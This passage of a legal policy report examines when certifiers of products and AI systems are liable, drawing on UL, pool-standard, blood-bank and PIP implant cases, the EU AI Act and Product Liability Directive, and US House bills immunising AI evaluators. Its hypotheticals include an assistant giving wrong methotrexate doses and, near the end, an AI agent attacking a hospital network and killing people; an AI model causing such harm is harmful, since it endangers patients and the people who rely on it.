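That decision is a warning for AI certifiers that promise continuous monitoring. A certifier that offers to watch for dangerous answers and withdraw certificates has undertaken more than a certifier that only tests a single version. It will also see more evidence of problems and will have to act on it in reasonable time.

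### Hazards outside the certifier's task

Raymond Dekens repaired small appliances for more than 35 years. Some of them contained asbestos, and he died in 1999 with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. His family sued UL, arguing that it had undertaken to protect him from this danger too when it certified small appliances as safe.

In *Dekens v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (2003), the California Court of Appeal upheld a judgment that UL had won without a trial. A UL manager stated that the organization tested small appliances for fire, electrical hazards and accident hazards such as sharp edges, and had never tested them for the medical risks of asbestos. The court distinguished *Hempstead*, where UL had undertaken to stop fire extinguishers from exploding, because UL had not undertaken to prevent cancer among repairmen.

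Some evidence supported the family. UL's standards allowed asbestos insulation in microwave ovens unless moisture could reach it, and its website described its testing as serving "public safety." At a 1979 congressional hearing on asbestos in hair dryers, UL's representatives said that a "listed" product was one UL had investigated for all foreseeable hazards. But they also said that UL had no medical expertise and used a disclaimer for hazards it could not evaluate, such as toxicity. The court found no sign in this evidence that UL had tested for disease risks.

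*Dekens* favors certifiers because the court looked mainly at what UL had tested. The UL mark on a coffee percolator doesn't list the hazards UL tested for, and a shopper might reasonably take it to mean that the percolator is safe in general. The court did not require UL to print the limits of its testing beside the mark.

The decision followed *Artiglio v. Corning Inc.* (1998), in which the California Supreme Court held that Dow Chemical's early toxicity tests on silicone were not an undertaking to ensure the safety of the breast implants that another company later made from it. Anyone who tests a general-purpose AI model could make a similar argument. For example, an evaluator that tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons could argue that it did not undertake to make the model safe for a pharmacy to use.

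A certifier can therefore protect itself best by defining its task narrowly and staying within that definition. A certificate might state that the certifier asked version 4.0 of the assistant 3,000 typed questions in English about adult doses. If a parent later uploaded a photo of a child's pill bottle and got a wrong answer, the certifier could say that it never undertook to check photos or children's doses.

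Other kinds of wording protect the certifier less. The Good Housekeeping seal promised replacement or a refund if a product was defective, and Hearst argued that this limited its liability. The court in *Hanberry* held that the promise had no effect on liability for a physical injury. A clause in the certifier's contract with the developer that caps damages at the certification fee generally would not bind the patient, who never agreed to it. A general statement that the certifier "does not guarantee safety" may also do little, because the patient's claim is that the testing was careless, not that a guarantee was broken. The contract's description of the services matters more, since a judge would use it to decide what the certifier undertook to do.

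A certifier that is sued can also try to recover its losses from the companies that made or sold the product. In *Toman v. Underwriters Laboratories, Inc* (1983), a woman was burned when her bedding and nightclothes caught fire, allegedly from a hair dryer, and UL was accused of carelessly approving the dryer. UL brought its own claims against the manufacturer and the distributor, and the First Circuit ruled on those claims. An AI certifier might write a right to reimbursement into its contract with the developer. That right would be worth little if the developer were bankrupt, which is also when the injured person would have the most reason to sue the certifier.

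Narrow wording on a certificate creates a conflict between the developer and the certifier. The developer wants the certificate to cover as many hazards as possible, because courts give weight to compliance only for the risks that the standard addresses. The certifier wants it to cover only what it can test well. A certificate for "medical answers" helps the developer in a lawsuit but exposes the certifier to liability, while one limited to "adult doses, typed questions, version 4.0" protects the certifier and weakens the developer's defense.

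### Organizations that write the standards

At first, courts mostly refused to hold organizations liable for writing safety standards that they left manufacturers to apply. *Beasock v. Dioguardi Enterprises* (1985) concerned a man who died after inflating a tire mounted on the wrong size of rim. A trade association had published guidelines matching tires to rims. A New York court rejected the claim against it because the association neither required manufacturers to follow the guidelines nor checked whether they did.

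The next several cases concerned the National Spa and Pool Institute (NSPI), a trade association of pool manufacturers and retailers that had published voluntary standards since 1959. In *Howard v. Poseidon Pools* (1986), a man was severely injured diving into an above-ground pool. According to Leagle, a case-law publisher, NSPI allegedly certified pools and recommended design changes. The New York court still dismissed the claim against NSPI because it had no authority to control the pool's manufacturer.

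*Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), from the New Jersey Superior Court, followed the same reasoning. Richard Meyers became quadriplegic after diving into the shallow end of a pool at a barbecue. He claimed that NSPI knew shallow diving was dangerous and failed to warn people, not that its standards were wrong. The judge found that expulsion was the only penalty members faced for ignoring the standards, and that the manufacturers could hardly have relied on a consensus they had helped to write. He added that the danger of diving into shallow water existed regardless of anything NSPI did.

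The Alabama Supreme Court took a different view in *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990). Kenneth Halpern bought a house with a pool that met NSPI's standards, including its rules on which pools could have a diving board. In 1988 he broke his neck diving from the board, and he died months later. An expert said the pool was too small for safe diving. The court held that NSPI had no duty to write standards but had to take reasonable care once it did. The standards referred to consumers' needs and to safety. Halpern had never heard of them, but the court said NSPI could still be liable if the builder had relied on them. NSPI's lack of control over its members did not excuse it.

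Halpern's representative had won only the right to continue the case, whereas the Washington Court of Appeals decided *Meneely v. S.R. Smith, Inc.* (2000) after a jury verdict. In 1991, 16-year-old Shawn Meneely ran along a jump board, dove into a friend's family's pool and hit the slope between the deep and shallow ends, which left him paralyzed from the neck down. The board was labeled as suitable for pools of a certain depth "Per N.S.P.I. Specifications."

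A June 1974 report that NSPI commissioned from the research firm Arthur D. Little found that water alone could not be relied on to slow a diver enough in a pool of practical depth. NSPI's diving board subcommittee noted that few divers got hurt and inferred that most must steer upward with their hands. It kept the standard and sent out a brochure on steering. In 1982 a consulting engineer recommended banning jump boards from this type of pool, but NSPI did not ban them.

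The jury held NSPI responsible for 60 percent of Meneely's $11 million in damages, or $6.6 million, and the appeals court affirmed. Washington's courts had not adopted section 324A, so the judges relied on a similar state rule about people who volunteer to protect others. They stressed that manufacturers followed the standards closely. A company that declared its own boards unsuitable for these pools would have lost sales to competitors that did not.

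The courts in *Meyers* (New Jersey) and *Meneely* (Washington) considered the same 1974 report. The *Meyers* judge thought it was too technical and inconclusive to make Meyers's injury foreseeable, while the *Meneely* court thought it had put NSPI on notice of a grave risk. The claims also differed because Meyers did not use a diving board and did not challenge the standard.

Courts split in a similar way over donated blood. William Snyder had heart surgery in New Jersey in August 1984 and contracted HIV from donated platelets. No direct test for the virus was available, but some blood banks were screening donors with other tests that identified many people at risk. The American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), which wrote the industry's standards and inspected and accredited its members, had declined to recommend such tests. Snyder sued it, and a jury held it 30 percent responsible, making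 its share of the $1.35 million in damages $405,000.

In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the association 6 to 1. The evidence of the association's influence was unusually strong. The director of the blood center that supplied the platelets called the association's standards "basically the Bible of the blood center" and said the center would have adopted a screening test if the association had recommended one. New Jersey's health department accepted the association's inspections in place of its own when renewing licenses. The association had also assured the public in 1983 that blood banks were taking every precaution, although the chairman of its committee on diseases spread by transfusion had privately written months earlier that his best guess was that AIDS was caused by an infectious agent that blood could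 spread.

The AABB argued that it should not be liable for taking the wrong side of a scientific debate, and that liability would discourage open discussion. The majority answered that a duty of care arises when harm is foreseeable, even if the evidence is inconclusive. In dissent, Justice Garibaldi would have treated the association more like a regulator and held it liable only for acting in bad faith.

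A California court reached the opposite conclusion about the same association's conduct in the same period. According to Reed Smith's *Bad Blood* (2000), the court in *N.N.V. v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1999) weighed foreseeability, how closely the conduct was connected to the injury, and the effects on the community. Foreseeability was the plaintiff's biggest obstacle. The court added that the association would not have breached a duty of care even if it had owed one.

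More recent decisions lean somewhat toward injured people. *Trade Association Tort Liability* describes *King* as a departure from earlier cases and reports that a federal court in Florida followed it after Hurricane Andrew tore off many roofs. The law firm Venable (2009) writes that such claims often succeed against trade associations that set standards, but that plaintiffs have difficulty when the association set none. These claims can seriously harm a small organization. According to Crowell & Moring, NSPI filed for bankruptcy protection in August 2002 to avoid defending several claims over its standards.

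Other trade associations told the court in *Meneely* that liability would discourage safety research. The court replied that its ruling was narrow, since NSPI had paid for a study that revealed the danger and then did not change its standard. The ruling could still discourage some research, because an association that never commissions a study will have less evidence against it than one that does, although under *King* it could be liable for writing a careless standard.

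### The claim against the pharmacy's certifier

If nobody tested version 4.1, as in the original case, the certifier would have a strong defense under *Dekens*, because it had undertaken to check only version 4.0. The patient would need evidence of a wider undertaking, such as a rule in the certification scheme that a certificate carries over to minor updates. A promise to monitor the assistant after release would also help. *FNS* would support the claim if pharmacists had told the certifier two days after the update that the assistant was confusing weekly and daily doses, and the certifier had left the certificate in force until the patient was hurt more than two weeks later. If the complaint had arrived the day before the injury, the certifier could argue that it had no reasonable chance to act.

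The claim is stronger if the certifier did test version 4.1. A certificate that covers harmful medical advice covers a wrong dose, so *Dekens* would not help the certifier unless the certificate excluded medicines of this kind. The patient would then have to prove carelessness. This may be difficult when evaluators disagree about how to score the same answers, because choosing one reasonable method over another is not negligent. The patient would have a stronger argument if the certifier departed from its own stated method, for example by asking only 300 dosing questions, all of which the assistant answered safely, when the standard called for 3,000.

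As with the developer's skipped retest, the patient must show that the 2,700 missing questions would probably have exposed the fault. If the fault affected only one answer in 10,000, the questions had about a 24 percent chance of exposing it, and the claim would probably fail even though the certifier was clearly careless. The patient must also show that the certifier would then have refused the certificate, or that the developer would have fixed the fault.

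Reliance would depend on how people used the certificate. If the app displayed a "certified" badge and the patient trusted the answer because of it, the case would resemble *Hanberry*. But the patient need not have seen the badge. Section 311 of the *Restatement (Second)*, the rule on careless statements that the *Hanberry* court quoted, also covers harm to people whom the speaker should expect to be in danger when someone else acts on the statement. If the pharmacy chain put the assistant in its app because of the certificate, its customers were the people in danger.

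Courts have also counted it in an injured person's favor when officials relied on a private approval, as fire officials did in *Hempstead*, building inspectors in *FNS* and the state health department in *Snyder*. If a state pharmacy board let chains use only certified assistants, the chain could not have used the assistant without the certificate, and the certifier could hardly argue that its approval made no difference. No such rule applies to the pharmacy in this example.

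The certifier's lack of control over the developer would probably be less of an obstacle for the patient than it was for the plaintiffs in *Howard* and *Meyers*. Those courts did not want to hold an association liable for manufacturers it could not control, but the patient would be suing the certifier for its own careless testing. A certifier also has some power over the developer because it can refuse or withdraw the certificate. UL could require a manufacturer to correct a product or remove the label, and the AABB could withhold accreditation.

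If a separate organization wrote the standard and left out medicines that patients take once a week, the certifier could have followed the standard and still missed the methotrexate error. The certifier would argue that it undertook only to test against the standard as written, and the patient would have to sue the organization that wrote it. *King* would support that claim and *Meyers* would weigh against it. The patient's best evidence would be that the organization had received reports of such errors and left the standard unchanged, as NSPI did. If the certifier wrote its own standard, the patient could make both claims against the certifier.

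If the developer cannot pay, a successful claim against the certifier might still not cover the patient's loss. A jury usually divides responsibility among everyone at fault, and the certifier's share may be small. If the loss was $4 million and the jury assigned the certifier 20 percent, the certifier's share would be $800,000. In some states each defendant owes only its own share, so the patient would never recover the bankrupt developer's part. In others the patient could collect more than that share from the certifier, perhaps the whole loss, and the certifier could then try to recover the excess from the developer.

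## How does European law treat certified products and the bodies that certify them?

In the United States, AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to seek certification. European Union (EU) law specifies which AI systems need an outside check, what makes a developer liable for an injury, and which defenses the developer can use. But it leaves national courts to decide when an injured person can sue the certifier, and French and German courts have reached different results in cases about the same certifier and the same breast implants.

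### Which AI systems need an outside check

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its strictest safety requirements on "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as risk management, accuracy and human oversight. The act calls an outside certifier a notified body. A national government approves this organization and reports it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, but the developer hires and pays it.

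Most developers of high-risk systems will not need a notified body. The act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and for seven of them, including hiring and education, the developer assesses its own system. The developer declares "on its sole responsibility" that the system complies, according to the text in INNOQ's *Conformity Assessment Procedure*.

The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, a biometrics developer that has applied harmonized standards can either assess itself or hire a notified body. One that has not must hire a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that the developer may choose any notified body, unless the customer is an EU institution or a police, immigration or asylum authority, in which case a public regulator does the assessment.

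The other high-risk group is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, when that law requires an outside assessment.

| Type of AI | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems that follow harmonized standards in full | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses | December 2, 2027 |
| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body | December 2, 2027 |
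| High-risk systems in the other seven areas | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Usually the notified body that already checks the product | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | Since August 2, 2025 |

The pharmacy assistant is not in any of the eight areas. If its developer sold it in Europe as a tool for advising patients on how to take their medicines, it would probably be a medical device. Most software that informs treatment decisions needs a notified body's approval under the EU's device rules. A general chatbot that sometimes answers the same questions would probably need no assessment at all.

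Harmonized standards are technical standards that European standards organizations write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. This presumption concerns compliance with the AI Act, so it doesn't oblige a court to find that the system was safe enough when it injured someone. It also doesn't extend to hazards the standard leaves out.

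Late standards are a large part of the reason the dates in the table are so distant. The rules for the eight areas were due to apply on August 2, 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. The law that postponed the rules took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amended act also keeps a grace period for systems already on the market, which are generally exempt from the high-risk requirements until their developers change the design significantly.

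According to VDE, a German engineering association that tests and certifies products, the act requires a new conformity assessment whenever a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification, except for changes that the developer planned and documented in advance. The FDA accepts similar change plans for AI medical devices. A notified body's certificate expires after at most five years, or four for systems in the eight areas.

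Developers of general-purpose models, such as the one underneath the pharmacy assistant, can sign and follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the act's requirements for such models until a harmonized standard is available. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Only a harmonized standard brings the formal presumption of conformity. Signing the code is a promise to the regulator, and no notified body checks or certifies that the developer keeps it.

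### The Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, injured people's right to compensation comes mainly from the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a law from 1985. The AI Act gives them no such right. Like American strict liability, the directive can hold a manufacturer liable even if it was careful.

The new directive applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original text said "after December 9". Because the old law covers only products sold before December 9, neither law would have covered a product first sold on that day. The EU corrected the date in May 2026. The date could matter for the pharmacy assistant if version 4.0 had been on sale for a year when version 4.1 came out in January 2027. The developer would argue that the old law still applied, and the patient would argue that the update was large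 enough to make the assistant a new product.

The directive removes several of the patient's difficulties under American law. It defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so the patient doesn't have to argue that the assistant is one. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient must then prove that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to show that the developer skipped a test or that the test would have found the fault.

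The patient would also have more companies to sue:

- The company that supplied the underlying model is liable if the model was defective and made the assistant defective.
- A pharmacy chain that puts its own brand on the assistant and presents itself as the manufacturer is liable as one.
- If the developer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too.

The developer can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that a pharmacist or certifier was also careless. A company that pays can usually seek a contribution from the other liable companies. But the directive doesn't list certifiers among those companies, so a claim against one has to rest on national law.

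### How compliance counts for and against the developer

Breaking a safety rule hurts a developer's case more than following one helps it. If the claimant shows that a product failed a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of harm that occurred, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the developer can rebut the presumption. A developer that complied gets no matching presumption. The court considers relevant safety requirements along with all the other circumstances, much as most American courts treat compliance as evidence.

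The defense of legal compliance covers only a defect that is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements." If a government required every medicines app to copy doses from an official list, and the list mistakenly gave the weekly methotrexate dose as a daily one, the developer could use the defense because the rule caused the defect. A developer whose assistant met every requirement but misstated the dose could not, because no rule caused the error. A notified body's certificate does not change this. Following a harmonized standard probably wouldn't either, since those standards are voluntary.

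Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product was sold. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software still within its control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The developer of the pharmacy assistant therefore couldn't defend version 4.1 by showing that a notified body had passed version 4.0. It could also be liable for leaving a dangerous old version in place, although the existence of a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective.

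A developer can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was within its control. Passing a certification test would be weak evidence for this. If version 4.1 had answered 3,000 dosing questions safely, that would show only that the certifier had missed the fault. Since the danger of daily methotrexate is well known, more questions about it might well have exposed the error. Some member states may also refuse this defense, by keeping existing laws that exclude it or adopting new ones for particular kinds of product.

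Many European courts order far less disclosure than American ones, but the directive lets the patient obtain the certifier's findings too. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can obtain relevant evidence in the developer's possession, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This rule seems well suited to AI, although the developer can again rebut the presumption with evidence.

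An EU member state that wanted to attract AI companies could not copy Ohio's HB 628 for these claims. The directive forbids member states to adopt rules more or less protective than its own, except where it allows them, and neither national law nor a contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person.

### National laws, and a second directive that failed

A directive takes effect mainly through the laws each member state passes to carry it out. The deadline for this one is December 9, 2026. If a state is late, the patient can't rely on the directive itself against a private developer. The EU's Court of Justice held this about another consumer directive in *Faccini Dori v. Recreb* (1994). National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the patient might have a claim against the state for its delay. A French patient and a Spanish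 patient hurt by the same answer could therefore have different rights until both countries have passed their laws.

The Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have made negligence claims over AI easier to prove by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, requiring them to presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what the AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

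The withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive matters most for people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. The Product Liability Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover someone who lost a job because a hiring system discriminated, and it doesn't apply to a deployer that neither made nor sold the product. Those claims, like claims against certifiers, depend on the negligence law of each member state.

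### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The European record on certifiers comes largely from one scandal. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants and sold them worldwide. EU law required a notified body to check PIP's quality system and, after 2003, the design of the implants. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a testing company based in Cologne, which approved the quality system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times.

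From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an industrial silicone that no authority had approved for use in the human body. TÜV always announced its visits, and before each one PIP's staff switched production back to the approved gel and hid evidence of the industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation that month, and courts later convicted its managers of fraud. Health authorities in several countries advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

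The reinsurance company Gen Re counted more than 400,000 potential claimants worldwide. PIP could not pay them. According to Neumann, in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*, its insurance covered only harm in France and the French overseas territories, and the EU's Court of Justice found in June 2020 that this limit was not discrimination on grounds of nationality. For most women outside France, TÜV was the obvious company left to sue.

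### What the Court of Justice required in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany on December 1, 2008, and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000. TÜV had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 but had never inspected PIP's business records or ordered a test of the implants. Schmitt argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim, and Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, sent questions about the EU's medical device rules to the Court of Justice.

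The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. It must, however, act with "all due diligence," and when there is evidence that a device may not meet the legal requirements, it must take every step necessary to establish whether the certificate can stand. The Court rejected the argument by TÜV and others that visits, tests and record checks were always optional, because a notified body could not do its job if it were free to ignore evidence of a problem.

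The Court also held that the notified body's role is to protect the people who use the devices, which contradicted the German appeal court's view that certification served only to get products onto the market. That purpose does not by itself give users a claim under EU law. The device rules did not cover compensation from notified bodies, so national law governs whether and when a careless body must pay. National rules must not treat these claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them impossible in practice.

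The first of these two points could also help the pharmacy's patient against the developer. Suppose version 4.1 was a substantial modification that legally required a new assessment, and the developer released it without one. The patient would argue that the developer breached a mandatory safety requirement, so the court must presume a defect. The developer would reply that the duty to be assessed is a formality, and that only the rules on accuracy protect against wrong doses. That reply is much weaker if outside assessments are meant to protect users, as the Court held for medical devices.

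### Germany: no warning sign, so no breach

Schmitt still lost. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the judges found that regular announced visits had been enough, because nothing before December 2008 had given TÜV cause to do more. They considered four possible warning signs:

- An American regulator had published a warning in 2001, but it concerned PIP's implants filled with salt water, and the lower court had found that TÜV learned of it only in 2011.
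- A British report from 2000 dealt with alternative fillings such as soybean oil and did not question PIP's reliability.
- A French regulator's report indicated, according to Schmitt's lawyers, that PIP had needed special monitoring since 2002. They had filed the report with the lower court but explained its significance only on the final appeal, which was too late.
- Silicone implants are dangerous, and a manufacturer can easily swap the gel without anyone noticing. The judges held that a general danger of this kind is not evidence against a particular manufacturer.

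Under the German court's reasoning, an AI certifier would not have to make surprise checks merely because everyone knows that a developer can change a model overnight and that users may not notice.

A second German case went better for the claimants. A health insurer sued TÜV for €50,287.15, the cost of replacement or removal surgery for 26 women. In *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), the Bundesgerichtshof held that the women could not rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV, because PIP had signed it to gain access to the market and not to protect patients. But they could sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, because the German law on medical devices is meant to protect patients through the notified body as well as the manufacturer. The court returned the case to the appeal court in Nuremberg, which had dismissed it without deciding whether TÜV had been careless. No later decision appears to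 have been published.

### France: twenty thousand implants and no gel

The French courts changed their position several times. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable to distributors and to about 1,700 women. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, the court awarded each woman €3,400 before an individual medical assessment, and TÜV had to pay €5.8 million. In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence decided that TÜV had met its obligations, so the women technically had to return the money.

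France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in October 2018 and sent the case to the appeal court in Paris. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament, the first appeal court had failed to consider whether TÜV would have learned from PIP's accounts that the company was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

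In January 2017, in a much larger case, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each claimant. Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* reported that the case concerned 20,000 victims in 14 countries. TÜV appealed, and on February 11, 2021, the Aix court upheld TÜV's liability, the first time an appeal court had done so, according to a statement from the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that more than 13,000 women were to receive €3,000 each, a total of at least €39 million.

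The Paris court reached the same conclusion on liability in May 2021, in the case that began in 2013. It held TÜV responsible only for the period from September 1, 2006, to April 6, 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. The ruling concerned about 2,500 women, though The Irish Times' *French court orders damages for thousands of victims of faulty breast implants* puts the number at 2,700.

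On May 25, 2023, the Cour de cassation made the finding of carelessness in the Aix case final. According to the court's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), PIP made about 20,000 of the implants in 2004 and bought no approved gel that year. PIP had deleted its purchases of the industrial gel from its computer records but had not falsified the figures for the approved gel. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits. They told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

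The French judges treated this mismatch as the warning sign that *Schmitt* requires. It should have led TÜV to make an unannounced visit, which would have exposed the fraud because PIP hid the industrial gel only when it knew auditors were coming. TÜV could also have asked the gel's only authorized supplier how much it had delivered. The court also held TÜV's French subsidiary responsible because its staff had worked on the audits under a subcontract.

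The Cour de cassation rejected the damages award and sent the question to the appeal court in Lyon, in a case with more than 8,500 parties. The Aix judges had made TÜV pay for implants certified from April 2001, although PIP began using the industrial gel in late 2002. The auditors should have noticed the mismatch at their visit of November 24 to 26, 2004, but not earlier, so their carelessness could not have caused a woman to receive an implant in 2003. Lyon's decision does not appear to have been published. The French high court ruled again in January and June 2024 that the certifier could be liable, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

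In another PIP ruling, the Cour de cassation recognized that women were harmed even when their implants showed no detectable fault, because the fraud left them in uncertainty and exposed them to a risk of complications. On similar reasoning, patients who had followed the assistant's advice for months might claim for their anxiety after learning that it confused doses, even if their own doses were all correct. But an implant stays in the body, while a patient can quickly check an old answer, so a court could easily refuse to extend the rule that far.

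Germany and France applied the same EU rule, and the outcomes differed mostly because of the evidence. Schmitt's lawyers argued that TÜV should have examined the invoices, but under *Schmitt* a notified body need not do so without a warning sign. The French claimants could use the criminal investigation, which showed that the auditors had already been looking at PIP's purchases and that those records contained the warning sign. The French result is more persuasive on the facts because the judges had the gel figures. It also demands a lot of auditors, who TÜV argued had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, estimate how much each type of implant needed, and allow for existing stock to find the mismatch. The figure of zero for 2004 makes that argument hard to accept.

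### Warning signs and insurance for AI certifiers

An AI certifier could face a similar mismatch. Suppose a notified body approved the pharmacy developer's rule that staff must test every update on 3,000 dosing questions. At its yearly audit, it sees a release log listing 14 updates but test results for only nine. Under the French reasoning, the five missing results are a warning sign, so the notified body would have to ask for them or test the current version itself. If it did neither, a patient hurt by one of the five untested updates would have a good argument that the notified body was careless. If it had never seen the release log and had received no complaints, *Schmitt* would protect it.

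The AI Act leaves notified bodies with much the same discretion that TÜV had. They must periodically audit the developer's quality system and may run further tests during these audits, but the act doesn't require unannounced visits. After the PIP scandal, a 2017 EU regulation required notified bodies to visit each medical device manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years, so an AI assistant that counts as a medical device would get more scrutiny than a face-recognition system.

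Article 31 of the AI Act requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance, unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. It sets no minimum amount. The older medical device rules contained nearly the same clause, and the Court of Justice held in *Schmitt* that a duty to insure doesn't by itself give injured people a right to sue. The AI Act has no rule on when a notified body must compensate injured people, so a patient would need a claim under national law, such as French or German law, before the insurance could pay out.

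The right amount of insurance cover is hard to estimate. If each of the 400,000 potential claimants cited by Gen Re received the €3,000 that the French courts awarded, the certifier's liability for a single manufacturer's products would be €1.2 billion.

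## Should an AI certifier be immune, fully liable or liable within limits?

A certifier facing claims on the scale of the PIP scandal would run out of money long before it paid the victims. Lawmakers could shield certifiers from lawsuits, require them to carry more insurance, or limit what each one owes. The leading House proposal of 2026 initially gave certifiers almost complete protection.

### The immunity in the House bills

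Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026. Section 112(r) of the draft would have made a licensed IVO immune from all claims under federal or state law for losses resulting from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it had assessed. As in the FRONTIER Act, such a risk had to threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion of property. The only exception was for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by willful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

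The draft took its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, the 2005 law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and treatments. Under that definition, a victim must prove that the defendant acted in all three of these ways:

1. intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose
2. knowingly, without legal or factual justification
3. in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit

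The PREP Act also makes this standard stricter than any form of negligence or recklessness. Suppose an IVO's staff skipped half their tests to meet a deadline and reported that they had run them all. The draft prohibited knowing misrepresentations, so the IVO would have broken the law. The victims' families would argue that deceiving the government is a wrongful purpose. The IVO would reply that its purpose was to finish on time, and a court might agree. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the regulator's guidance could not be liable for willful misconduct. Businesses that lost only property would have no claim, even against an IVO that lied.

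The June draft copied the PREP Act hastily. It required a victim's complaint to describe misconduct relating to "the covered countermeasure administered to or used by" the victim, which makes sense for a vaccine but not for an AI model. More importantly, the draft included no compensation fund for victims. The PREP Act has one, though it has paid few people.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, contained the same immunity almost word for word. It dropped the stray phrase and the rule that victims must plead every element of their claim in detail, but it still barred discovery until the IVO had a chance to seek dismissal. A family would therefore need facts about what the IVO knew before the family could demand the documents containing those facts. It could, however, read a redacted copy of the IVO's report. The section-by-section summary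 of the bill by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan does not mention the immunity. It is unclear whether Trahan's later revision keeps the immunity.

The wording has some odd effects. If an AI agent's attack on a hospital network killed 60 people, a careless IVO would be immune, but if the attack killed 40, the families could probably sue it under ordinary state law. The IVO might argue that the attack could easily have killed more, so a catastrophic risk had still materialized.

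The bill's immunity also does not cover an IVO that raises a false alarm, although it covers one that misses a danger. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model. If the IVO was wrong, the developer might sue it for lost sales, and the immunity would not apply because no catastrophe had occurred. A contract or the legal protection for reports to the government might defeat the claim, but a cautious IVO could still decide that not reporting carried less legal risk. Protecting good-faith referrals would change the law less than protecting careless approvals, and it would do more for safety.

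Finally, the immunity provision covers the licensed IVO but does not mention its subcontractors. A small biology laboratory that runs one part of an assessment could face lawsuits from which the much larger IVO that hired it is immune.

### Other bills and the state laws

Under some of the competing bills, government evaluators would do much of the certifying. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Celeste Maloy said the SAFE AI Act would bring in "an outside set of eyes." People who blamed those evaluators for a disaster would have to sue the United States, which allows some claims over its employees' negligence but not over their policy judgments.

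The Supreme Court applied that limit to a government certificate in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). After a lavatory fire killed most of the people on board a Boeing 707, the victims' relatives and the airline argued that federal inspectors had carelessly certified the plane. The Court unanimously rejected the claims because the agency had made a policy choice to spot-check manufacturers' work. Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, the Court let the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine sue on the claim that the government had licensed it without receiving test data that its own rules required.

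People could therefore sue the government if its evaluators skipped a mandatory AI test, but probably not if the evaluators chose a poor method. The MONITOR Act would leave the final decision on a model's release to the government, so people suing over a bad approval would face similar obstacles. They could still sue any private IVO involved, unless the act protected it.

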